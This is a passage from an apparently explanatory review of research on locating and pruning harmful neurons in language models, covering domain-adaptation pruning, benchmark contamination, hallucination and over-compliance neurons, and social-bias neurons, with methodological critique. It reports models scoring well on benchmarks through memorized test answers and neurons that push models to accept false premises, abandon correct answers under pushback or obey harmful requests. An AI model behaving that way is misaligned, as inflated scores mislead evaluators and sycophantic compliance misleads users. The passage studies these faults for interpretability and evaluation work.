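The BoolQ results fit this expectation. Pruning the top 10% of neurons improved Llama 3.1 by 5.6 points, out of a maximum gain of 7.1. On SST2, pruning the top 10% added only 1.1 points out of a maximum of 3.3, and pruning the next 15% added the other 2.2. The ranking on SST2 therefore doesn't put the most harmful neurons first.

The pruned shares are also large. The best result on BoolQ required deleting 35% of a layer, or about 5,000 of its 14,336 neurons, and the lowest-ranked of these are hardly prominent. Keeping the top 10% and pruning only the next 25% would show how much the prominent neurons contribute.

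### Choosing among 256 options with ten questions

With 32 layers and eight shares, the search has 256 options to compare on ten questions. Suppose that pruning made no difference, and that every option had a 0.8 chance of getting each question right. The chance that a given option gets all ten right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

so we would expect about 256 × 0.107 ≈ 27 perfect scores by luck alone.

The options aren't independent, because they are versions of one model answering the same ten questions. The expected number of perfect scores is still 27, but the actual number could be very different. Nearly every option may get a perfect score if the questions happen to be easy, or none may if one question is very hard. Either way, ten right answers are weak evidence that an option is good.

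The test results address part of this objection, because the search did not use the test questions to choose the option. For LLaMA 2 on SST2, the layer it picked also had the lowest test error of any layer, 6.46% compared with 11.13% without pruning. If the ten questions carried no information about which layer to prune, the search would have had a 1 in 32 chance of picking that layer. This is only one model and one task, but it suggests that ten questions can be more informative than the arithmetic implies.

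Ali and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure for Llama 3.1 on BoolQ with five random adaptation sets of each size:

| Questions in the adaptation set | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.93% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 82.57% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 82.43% | 0.02 |

The unpruned model scored 75.19%, so the gain with ten questions is about twelve times the standard deviation. Luck in the search can't explain the gain on BoolQ, because a lucky choice would do well on the ten questions that produced it but no better than the unpruned model on the other 3,270.

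But this doesn't show that the chosen layer contains a domain-specific mechanism. The researchers don't report which layer each of the five searches chose. If they all chose the same one, that would support the idea that something in that layer does harm. If they chose different layers and got similar gains, the explanation would have to be something that pruning can fix in many layers. With 100 questions, the standard deviation is smaller than the 0.03 points that a single test question is worth, so the five searches must have ended with almost identical scores, most likely because they chose nearly the same neurons. With ten questions, the searches could have differed more.

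The main results for LLaMA 2 may also be slightly too high. The researchers tried seven numbers of scoring questions, from 5 to 100, and ten gave the best test accuracy on both BoolQ and SST2. On BoolQ, ten questions gave 78.1%, while the other sizes gave 76.2 to 78.0%.

### When the model makes no mistakes to fix

In another experiment, the researchers chose adaptation questions according to whether Llama 3.1 already answered them correctly:

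| Adaptation questions | BoolQ | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 75.19 | 88.87 |
| Chosen at random | 82.35 | 92.14 |
| All answered correctly | 85.25 | 92.14 |
| All answered wrongly | 79.81 | 87.50 |

The best result on BoolQ came from questions that the model already got right, which is hard to reconcile with the method as described. If the unpruned model scores ten out of ten, no pruned version can do better. Every option that keeps all ten answers right ties for the best score, and the researchers give no rule for breaking ties. The search can therefore reject options that do damage, but it can't use the ten answers to identify an option that will gain ten points on the test set.

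Perhaps so many options improve accuracy on BoolQ that almost any of them would work. The rule for breaking ties may happen to favor a good layer. Or the search may have used different questions from those used for scoring. The introduction and one appendix describe a single set of ten questions for both steps, while the methods section mentions a "held-out validation set" and the pseudocode lists it separately. A separate set would resolve the puzzle, but the method would then need more than ten labeled questions.

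Ties must also be common in ordinary use. A model with 88.87% accuracy answers ten random questions all correctly about 31% of the time, and at Qwen's 96.8% accuracy on COPA, this rises to about 72%.

When the adaptation set contained only wrong answers, pruning lowered SST2 accuracy to 87.50%, below that of the unpruned model. The researchers suggest that mistakes have many causes besides domain-specific mechanisms. The search method may be just as responsible, because a set with no right answers can't show whether pruning turns right answers into wrong ones. For example, a pruned model that swapped "positive" and "negative" would get all ten questions in the adaptation set right but only about 11% of the test set.

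### The random control

Random pruning barely changed accuracy. For the three newer models, 12 of the 18 random-pruning scores equal the unpruned score to two decimals, and the other six differ by at most 0.04 points. Ali and colleagues take this as confirmation that their ranking finds neurons that cause problems.

The scores before and after random pruning are closer than we would expect if many neurons were deleted. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, yet random pruning didn't change the score of either Llama 3.1 or Mistral by even 0.01 points. If it had changed 100 answers, each as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the changes would have canceled exactly only about 8% of the time. Deleting very few neurons would explain the match, but that would be a poor comparison for a method that deletes up to 40% of a layer. The researchers don't report how many neurons they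 deleted at random or from which layers.

Some of the random-pruning scores are probably averages over several draws. Each sentence in SST2 is worth 0.11 points, so a single run on the same test set can't differ from the baseline by 0.03 points, as Llama 3.1's score does. By contrast, the targeted-pruning score comes from the best of 256 options, chosen using ten questions. A fair control would use the same ten questions to choose the best of 256 random deletions, then test it. If some random deletions help and others hurt, their average could equal the baseline while the chosen one beats it. Nothing in the paper indicates that the random sets were selected this way.

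Random pruning can reduce accuracy. It lowered LLaMA 2's accuracy on COPA from 70.80% to 66.00%, which is 24 fewer correct answers out of 500.

### Gate, up and down

The researchers also scored and pruned Llama 3.1's neurons using the up and down matrices instead of the gate matrix:

| Matrix | BoolQ | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 75.19 | 88.87 |
| Gate | 82.35 | 92.14 |
| Up | 81.84 | 91.02 |
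| Down | 79.53 | 90.36 |

The experiment can't support their suggestion that the gate matrix may contain more harmful mechanisms because it controls the flow of information through the block. A neuron adds act(g · x) × (u · x) × d to the residual stream, so setting its gate row g, its up row u or its write vector d to zero removes the neuron and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Pruning the same list of neurons therefore gives the same model whichever matrix we edit, and the accuracies can differ between matrices only because the scoring and search produced different lists.

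Oddly, the up and down matrices gave different lists. Multiplying either u or d by α scales the neuron's output by α, so both matrices should give the neuron the same score if that score is the sum of the attributions to its weights. Yet the results differ by 2.3 points on BoolQ. The researchers may have used different adaptation questions for each matrix. Or they may have treated the down matrix's 4,096 outputs as its neurons, in which case they deleted coordinates of the residual stream in that test. The gate's ranking can differ from the others when many neurons change together, because α passes through the function act.

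### Answer bias

A model has an answer bias if it favors some answers regardless of the question. *Beyond Performance* (2024) found substantial answer bias in ten language models across 279 classification tasks. The bias persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning.

Suppose a group of neurons adds 1 to the logit of "yes" on every BoolQ question. When the correct answer is "no" and the rest of the model favors it by less than 1, the group makes the model answer "yes" instead. Deleting the group fixes these mistakes without improving the model's reading comprehension. The top-logit score would tend to find such a group, because the group raises the top logit whenever the model answers "yes".

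Answer bias is an especially plausible explanation for the gains on MMLU. The benchmark covers 57 subjects, and the ten questions used for adaptation can come from at most ten of them. Questions on subjects as different as law and algebra all use the answer letters A to D, but they are unlikely to involve the same faulty line of reasoning.

*Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that removing parts of a model linked to letter bias can produce gains of a similar size. The researchers shuffled the options in 32 questions and compared the model's internal states when it answered correctly and when it didn't. They then zeroed the rows of the unembedding matrix that responded most strongly to the difference, 32 in Llama 3 and Mistral and 128 in Bloomz. Each row reads one coordinate of the residual stream, so these are not MLP neurons.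 The table shows results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The imbalance measures how far the model's choice of letters differs from the distribution of right answers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Imbalance before | Imbalance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52.3% | 56.7% | 0.494 | 0.302 |
| Bloomz-7b1 | 43.9% | 46.8% | 0.283 | 0.191 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 67.4% | 67.2% | 0.040 | 0.040 |

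Accuracy rose in Llama 3 and Bloomz, which were strongly biased toward options D and A respectively, but not in Mistral, which had little bias. Both biases were stronger on questions the models got wrong. Choi and colleagues got a larger gain by adding an "I don't know" option to each question and then taking the original option the model ranked highest. This raised Llama 3's accuracy to 60.7% without changing the model.

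Mistral also gained least on average in the pruning study, as we would expect if pruning corrects answer bias. But the two studies used different versions of Mistral and Llama, and mostly different tasks.

For lettered options, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, provide a way to check. They ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once at every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. Multiplying the two gives a standard measure of bias:

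overall unevenness of letters = flip rate × positional skew

Across 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate had a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Correcting for a model's bias toward certain answer letters lowered the skew but hardly changed the flip rate. Pruning should have the same effect if it only corrects a letter bias, but it should also lower the flip rate if it helps the model work out the answers. Ok and colleagues add that a model can also flip less by repeatedly choosing the same wrong option, so a test needs to track accuracy too.

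For BoolQ, counting how often the model answers "yes" before and after pruning would be enough. Ali and colleagues report neither these counts nor the letters the models chose.

The term "domain-specific mechanism" is broad enough that it could cover an answer bias. But removing such a bias wouldn't support the researchers' further claim that the pruned model reasons more robustly.

### Prompts and answer formats

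Pruning may also have helped the models cope with unclear instructions. The BoolQ prompt asks whether the answer to a question is "encapsulated in the passage" and requests a "yes" or "no". A model that took the prompt literally would say "yes" whenever the passage contained the answer, even if the answer was "no". The NLI prompt offers "true", "false" and "unclusive" as labels. The COPA prompt asks for the most reasonable "question", although the options are causes or effects.

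The scores could easily reflect problems with the format of the model's answers. They are based on the top token from the whole vocabulary, which may not be one of the permitted answers. If a chat model tends to begin its reply with "The" or "Based", neurons that favor those words get the highest scores. Deleting them could make the model give its label immediately, which would raise its measured accuracy if the grader checks only the start of the reply. Ali and colleagues don't explain how they extract answers from the output, so it is hard to know how much this matters.

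SST5, where Qwen made the largest gain of all, has labels of different lengths. "Very positive" and "very negative" also begin with the same word, so the first word of the answer can't distinguish them. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models favor some labels because of their length, and that correcting for this bias improves accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA 2's accuracy on SST5 rose from 28.2% with instructions alone to 53.2% with five solved examples added to the prompt. This 25-point gain is more than twice the largest gain from pruning and required no change to the model. The examples also left fewer errors for other methods to correct. Amplifying attention heads added 7.2 points without the examples but only 0.9 with them.

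Pruning might lose its advantage in the same way. Anyone with ten labeled questions could put them in the prompt instead, so few-shot prompting is the obvious comparison, but Ali and colleagues tested all their models without examples in the prompt.

### Tests on other tasks

The researchers conclude that pruning forces a model to rely on more general representations. In every experiment, though, the adaptation and test questions came from the same data set and used the same prompt. The results show that pruning adapts a model to a task, but the researchers didn't test whether the pruned model does better on a different one. The copying study included such a test.

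A simple test would be to prune a model using SST2, then evaluate it on the same sentences with "good" and "bad" as the labels. If pruning removed a faulty way of judging sentiment, the gain should remain with the new labels. If it only corrected a preference for the word "positive" or "negative", most of the gain should disappear. Film reviews from another source would be a harder test.

Pruning could also damage abilities that short answers don't reveal, since it removes up to 40% of a layer for every token the model processes. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that using an answer-token score to guide pruning could make a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks collapse while barely changing its perplexity. That study did not test the method of Ali and colleagues, so its finding may not apply to that method. But nobody appears to have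 checked whether a Llama model that answers more yes/no questions correctly after pruning is worse at solving long problems.

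## Finding harmful neurons by comparing models or outcomes

Researchers can also look for harmful neurons by comparing a faulty model with a sound one, or a model's wrong answers with its right ones. They find neurons that behave differently in the two cases, then intervene on them to see whether the fault disappears. Ranking neurons by activation or top logit doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it can't separate neurons that cause mistakes from neurons the model needs.

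### Neurons that inflate test scores

If a benchmark's test questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes the score overstate the model's ability.

In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated some copies of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B and kept others clean. They fine-tuned the contaminated copies on half of the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, or on GPT-4's paraphrases of the same questions. They used this data once for some copies and five times for others. They fine-tuned the clean copies on GSM8K's official training problems, problems from a different benchmark called MATH, or only general instructions.

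To find the neurons responsible, the researchers gave a contaminated model and a clean one the same benchmark questions. They compared each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, using the root-mean-square difference over the N questions:

difference(j) = √[(1/N) × Σ (aⱼ(xᵢ, contaminated) − aⱼ(xᵢ, clean))²]

Suppose a neuron's activation is always 2 in the clean model and −2 in the contaminated one. The two activations differ by 4, but they have the same size, so ranking neurons by activation size would miss the change. A large difference shows that training changed the neuron, but not that the change affects the answer.

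They therefore also tested neurons by activation patching, in groups of 512 neighbors. They replaced each group's activations with those of the base model, which is the original model before fine-tuning. A solution to a math problem runs to many tokens, so they repeated the replacement at every one:

1. Run the base model on the text so far and store the group's activations.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same text, using the stored activations for that group.
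3. Add the token that the fine-tuned model produces, and start again.

Each group then gets a causal score:

score = (drop in the contaminated model's accuracy) + 1 − (drop in the clean model's accuracy)

If patching lowers the contaminated model's accuracy from 80% to 50% and the clean model's from 20% to 18%, the score is 0.30 + 1 − 0.02 = 1.28. A group scores 1 if patching it has no effect or lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount.

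Patching about 5,000 neurons, or 1.4% of those in LLaMA2-7B, lowered a contaminated model's accuracy to roughly that of a clean model and barely changed the clean model's accuracy. After 20,000 neurons were patched, both models got worse. The table shows accuracy on the leaked half of the GSM8K test set with 5,000 neurons patched.

| LLaMA2-7B's extra training | Before patching | After patching |
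|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 46.5% | 26.8% |
| Official GSM8K training problems | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| MATH problems | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% |

The harm here is a misleading score, so a successful intervention lowers accuracy. Almost any damage to a model also lowers its accuracy, which makes success harder to recognize. The clean copies provide the evidence that patching did more than damage the models.

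Two of those copies, the models trained on MATH and on general instructions, are a weak test. Before patching, they scored within two points of the base model on GSM8K. Patching makes a model behave more like the base model, so these two had almost no gain to lose.

### A shortcut or real learning?

The model trained on GSM8K's official training problems is a better test, because it had learned something relevant without seeing the test questions. Patching lowered its score by 6.5 points. The same kind of model lost 4.3 points when built on Mistral-7B and 4.6 when built on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

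Zhu and colleagues attribute it to an "input shortcut", meaning that the model had learned the benchmark's format and gained an unfair advantage. But the model may also have learned some math from practice problems, as people do, and patching could have removed some of that learning.

Scores on other problems help separate the two explanations. The researchers also tested the models on OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of math problems that they treat as uncontaminated. The table shows how many points each model gained over its base model after training on the official GSM8K problems.

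| Model | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on OpenMathInstruct-2 | GSM8K gain left after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 16.5 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6 | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

LLaMA 3 improved on GSM8K but hardly at all on the other problems, so patching probably removed only familiarity with the benchmark. Mistral improved by 11 points on the other problems, and patching removed almost half of its gain on GSM8K, which probably included some real learning. Because the two tests differ in difficulty, these gains are only roughly comparable.

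The choice of clean model may explain why patching removes both. A contaminated model differs from one trained on MATH in everything it learned from GSM8K, including the format, the usual steps and the remembered answers. A model trained on the official GSM8K problems would share most of the format and steps, so comparing the contaminated model with it would isolate mainly the memorization. The paper doesn't specify which clean model the researchers used to find the neurons.

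When the researchers trained LLaMA2-7B five times on another benchmark, MAWPS, patching the same neurons lowered its MAWPS score from 83.2% to 38.5%. The base model scored 29.1%. The neurons therefore do more than store answers to GSM8K questions. They may help the model retrieve memorized answers in general, or they may be the ones that training on math problems changes most. On MMLU, patching changed the scores of the GSM8K and MATH models by less than two points.

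The researchers also patched 19 public models whose training data they didn't control. One, llamaRAGdrama, fell from 45.2% to 21.7% on GSM8K. Its original score was probably inflated, because it had scored only 15.5% on the math part of MixEval, a newer benchmark designed to resemble real user queries. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that patched scores have a rank correlation above 0.95 with MixEval. But calculated from the published scores of all 19 models, the correlation was already about 0.92 before patching and rose to about 0.97.

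The method needs a lot of computation. Finding the neurons for one model design took 78 hours on three A100 processors, and every later test requires running the base model alongside the model under test. It also relies on the base model being clean, which the researchers acknowledge they can't guarantee.

### Patching memorized answers into a base model

Activation patching can also run the other way, copying activations from a faulty model into its base model to see whether they produce the fault. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier researchers had found that this model's benchmark scores rose even when reinforcement learning rewarded it at random or for wrong answers. A likely explanation is that the model had memorized test questions during its original training, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to use what it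 had memorized.

Changes in perplexity support this explanation. As training with wrong rewards went on, the model got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500, a benchmark it had probably seen, but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. A Llama model trained the same way got worse at both.

When Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained Qwen model into its base model, those from MLP blocks restored much more of the accuracy gain than those from attention heads. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of memorized answers. They narrowed the range to these layers by also using changes in the model's internal predictions. The patching results alone were not enough, because recovery was also high in earlier layers and dropped sharply only at layer 21.

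They then scaled selected MLP neurons in these layers and could raise or lower the performance that came from contamination. But they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward, and some of those gains could reflect real improvement. The GSM8K experiment has the same ambiguity.

### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a single model's right and wrong answers to find neurons associated with hallucination, which is when a model gives a plausible but false answer.

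They tested each model on trivia questions from the TriviaQA data set, asking each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. This removed questions whose outcome depended on luck. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the model's answer, so that phrases such as "The answer is" wouldn't dilute the comparison.

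For each neuron, the researchers measured the length of the vector it added to the residual stream and divided it by the length of the MLP block's whole output. This ratio ignores direction, so it still measures a form of prominence. They then compared outcomes by training a classifier to recognize the answer words of false answers. The classifier gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted contributions. A penalty on large weights reduces most of them to exactly zero, and the neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

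H-neurons are very rare, making up 0.35 in every thousand neurons in Mistral-7B (about 160) and 0.02 in every thousand in Llama-3.1-8B (about nine). Across six models, classifiers built from H-neurons correctly judged 70 to 84% of TriviaQA answers, while those built from equal numbers of random neurons correctly judged 56 to 68%. The H-neuron classifiers mostly worked on other kinds of question too. An exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where H-neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%.

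The same classifiers also worked on the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons acquire their role during the original training.

### What happened when researchers scaled them

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. At higher factors, the models were generally more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading information in the prompt, give up a right answer when the user objected, or obey a harmful request. Each increase of 1 in the factor raised this compliance by an average of about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, though the rise wasn't always steady. Gao and colleagues don't report scaling random neurons for comparison.

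The researchers call this behavior over-compliance and suggest that it also causes hallucination, because the model will invent an answer to satisfy the user. Whether less compliance is an improvement depends on the task. In the test with misleading information, the model must answer from a passage that contains invented facts, and the benchmark counts the passage's answer as correct. Suppressing the neurons therefore tends to lower the benchmark score, although the researchers count the reduced compliance as a benefit.

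A weaker penalty selects more neurons, including some that the model needs for ordinary language. To limit the harm from suppressing those, they chose the penalty that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's own TriviaQA accuracy with the selected neurons suppressed. Even so, they conclude that simple suppression isn't enough to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

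Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, with a few changes. The classifiers again detected false answers, but zeroing the neurons made the models slightly less accurate:

| Model and test | Unchanged | H-neurons zeroed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
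| MedGemma, biomedical questions | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues interpret the drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. The effect is small, and pruning the neurons lowered accuracy instead of improving it.

The result may still be compatible with over-compliance. A model that guesses less gives fewer false answers but also fewer lucky correct ones. The grader in this study counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy couldn't rise when the model declined to answer instead of inventing something. A fairer test would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

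In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) zeroed H-neurons in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. They conclude that the neurons mark hallucination rather than cause it. For example, a neuron that becomes active when the model is unsure would predict mistakes without causing them.

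Redundancy is another possible reason. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier can use just one, and which one is selected may be almost arbitrary. Zeroing that neuron leaves the signal available from the other. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, any two of the resulting sets typically shared only about half to two-thirds of their combined members.

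The neurons also differ between subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on six kinds of task, including law, finance and computer code. They measured the chance that a classifier would score a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 means guessing. The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity it associated with mistakes mostly accompanied right answers there. Cavus and colleagues got a better result, 0.868, when they trained on trivia and tested on biomedical questions, but both tasks ask for short factual answers.

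### Neurons behind social stereotypes

Stereotypes allow a more direct comparison, because a researcher can name both the biased answer and an alternative. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) asked models to fill blanks such as "[___] are always too sensitive about things". They subtracted the probability of the alternative, "Men", from that of the stereotyped word, "Women", and used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each neuron widened this gap. As with copying errors, the score measures a neuron's effect on the fault itself, and its sign shows whether the neuron increases or reduces the bias.

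For comparison, they also selected neurons that fired often on one kind of stereotyped sentence and rarely on other sentences, including neutral ones from Wikipedia. They zeroed each set of neurons and tested the models in four languages on BBQ, a separate benchmark of questions about people from different social groups.

| Model | Bias, unchanged | Bias, firing-based neurons zeroed | Bias, gap-based neurons zeroed | General accuracy, unchanged | General accuracy, gap-based neurons zeroed |
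|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer worked much better than choosing them by when they fired. The researchers found the neurons with one data set and tested them on another with a different format, so the result is more convincing than a gain on more questions of the same kind would be.

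Some of the large fall in Llama's bias score may come from damage rather than fairer judgment, because the model also lost 10.3 points of general accuracy. The bias score is the share of stereotyped choices minus the share of choices that go against the stereotype, so a model that answered at random would score zero. The BBQ questions used here don't contain enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is always "unknown". Comparing the share of "unknown" answers before and after zeroing would help to settle whether Llama's judgment improved. Olmo's bias fell by about a quarter, and it lost only 1.5 points of general accuracy.

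Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, show what can go wrong when a comparison ignores direction. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a Christian or a Muslim applying for a job, and ranked neurons by the size of the difference in activation. They then zeroed up to 40 of them. These are the BBQ scores for religion, in percent, where a negative score means that the model leans against the stereotype:

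| Model | Neurons zeroed | Too little information | Enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Zeroing more neurons could reduce the bias, increase it or reverse it. Martra and colleagues explain that their score mixes neurons that strengthen a stereotype with others that restrain it, so the result depends on which kind dominates. They didn't zero random neurons for comparison, so some of the change may not be specific to the neurons they chose. The 1B model kept 99.5% of its general performance on average, so the deletions did little damage overall, though this doesn't show that they were useful.

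Other researchers have had more consistent results with scores that keep the direction. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) traced stereotyped associations to small groups of neurons. Suppressing them reduced stereotyped behavior and had little effect on performance in software-engineering tasks. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) proposes strengthening neurons that carry knowledge about bias instead of suppressing those that produce it, which avoids deleting neurons that are also useful.

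### What each comparison requires

Ranking neurons by activation or top logit requires only a model and some prompts. Comparisons require more preparation, and they support different conclusions:

| Comparison | What it requires | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated and clean models | A trusted base model and copies with a known fault | Whether restoring earlier activations removes the fault and spares a sound model |
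| Right and wrong answers | Many graded answers from one model | Which neurons predict mistakes |
| Biased and alternative answers | Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Which neurons push toward the faulty answer |
| Prompts that differ in one attribute | Matched pairs of prompts, without answers | Which neurons respond to that attribute |

A search for harmful neurons can include a check for side effects. The causal score that Zhu and colleagues used penalizes neurons that a clean model needs, and Gao and colleagues selected H-neurons partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions without them. The studies of social bias chose neurons first and measured the damage afterward. Checking during the search might have excluded some bias neurons that Llama needed for general knowledge.

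Comparing answers can require very little data if the target is precise. Li and colleagues scored neurons on the correct option relative to the others, and used only five examples per task to find helpful and harmful neurons. They discarded any neuron that ranked among the most helpful on one example and the most harmful on another. This removes neurons whose effect depends on the question, which a simple average could hide. With only five examples, however, a neuron may look consistent just because none of them triggered the opposite effect.

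## Testing whether a neuron or a group causes the harm

An attribution score, or a difference between a faulty model and a sound one, only gives us suspects. To find out whether a group of neurons causes a fault, a researcher has to intervene on the group and compare the result with what happens to an ordinary group of the same size. Several choices in this test can produce a false result:

| Step | Warning sign |
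|---|---|
| Fix the measure of performance in advance | One measure improves while a related one gets worse |
| Choose what replaces the activations | Zeroing helps, but a realistic value doesn't |
| Choose how many neurons to remove together | Repeating the measurement gives a different ranking |
| Remove random groups for comparison | Some random groups help just as much |
| Repeat the test on fresh data | The gain disappears, or a new search picks different neurons |
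| Check other tasks | The model gets worse at them |

### Which tokens to measure

The measure is especially hard to choose when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Himanshu Mishra studied this problem in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, mostly by pruning attention heads. Mishra tested four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on math problems from GSM8K. Two were ordinary Qwen2.5 models, and DeepSeek trained the other two to imitate its reasoning model R1.

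Mishra scored each head by replacing its output with its average value and measuring how much the model's loss rose. The loss can cover all the reasoning tokens or only those of the final answer.

The final answer gave almost no information about which heads matter, because the models had already stated it in their reasoning and only had to copy it. Their average loss on it was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, equivalent to a probability of at least 99.6% for the right answer. If a model writes that 6 × 7 is 48 and then answers 48, a score based on the final token identifies the components that copied the 48 rather than those that made the mistake.

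In the two DeepSeek models, a single head received at least 96% of the total score, which left the order of the other heads almost arbitrary. Mishra then pruned enough of the lowest-scoring heads in each model to halve its accuracy when the ranking came from the reasoning tokens. The table shows how many more points of accuracy each model lost when the same number of heads was pruned using a ranking from the final answer.

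| Model | Heads pruned | Extra points lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The damage is clear in the two small models, where it appeared in all five repetitions. The 7B models had only three repetitions each, and their results varied too much to support a conclusion. Some of the damage in the small models was to formatting. Only 56 to 64% of their responses had the right format after pruning by the final answer, compared with over 97% after pruning by the reasoning.

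Mishra also scored heads on the final answer with the reasoning deleted from the context. The answer was then much harder to predict, so the score was informative, but pruning by it still lowered the small models' performance by 27.6 and 35.9 points. Scoring heads by how much they help a model answer immediately is therefore a poor way to find the heads it needs to work through a problem.

### How perplexity can hide damage

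Mishra's abstract describes perplexity as barely moving while accuracy collapsed. That doesn't fit the smaller DeepSeek model, whose loss on reasoning tokens rose by 3.18, enough to multiply perplexity by about 24. The evidence for a mismatch comes from the 7B models, where pruning by the final answer gave a slightly lower loss than pruning by the reasoning, but in the ordinary Qwen model accuracy was 20.5 points lower. Since this accuracy difference could be due to chance, the study is only weak evidence that perplexity and accuracy diverge.

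Pruning could barely raise perplexity yet make a model much less likely to write a correct solution. A perplexity test averages over every token and gives the model the correct preceding text each time. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and pruning lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.99 to 0.5 at four of them. The average loss rises by only 0.014, and perplexity by 1.4%. But when the model writes the solution itself, its chance of getting all four tokens right falls from 96% to 6%.

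Perplexity can also rise sharply without a loss of accuracy, because a model may become less sure of its wording and still reach the right answer. Researchers have to choose which of the two to report before they run the test, since reporting whichever one improved can make almost any deletion look beneficial.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a question that the model gets wrong, and each unit of activation lowers the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 0.4 logits. The neuron is then lowering the lead by 1.2. If the rest of the model stays the same, four common replacements have these effects:

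| Replacement | New activation | Change in the right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +1.2 |
| Average over many questions | 2.5 | +0.2 |
| Patched from a question the model gets right | 2.4 | +0.24 |
| Peak, the highest value on any question | 8 | −2.0 |

Using the neuron's average instead of zero shows that five-sixths of the harm is a constant that the neuron adds on every question. The patched value confirms that the neuron behaves almost the same way when the model is right. Its response to this particular question therefore contributes little to the mistake, even though zeroing makes the neuron look like a major cause.

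Setting the neuron to its peak value tests whether higher activation makes the fault worse. If it does, this strengthens the case that the neuron causes the fault, but less than it may seem to, because an activation of 8 where the neuron normally outputs 3 can disrupt later layers in ways that never occur in ordinary use. Many harmless neurons would probably also lower accuracy if forced that high.

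Zeroing a neuron is usually the right way to predict what pruning it will do, but replacing its output with an average or patched value is more useful for finding out why pruning helps. The average can be a value the neuron never produces. For example, a neuron that outputs 6 on half the questions and −6 on the other half has an average of zero. A patched value comes from a real run, but even realistic values can ruin a model's performance, as happened with the keystone neurons.

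### When zero and average agree

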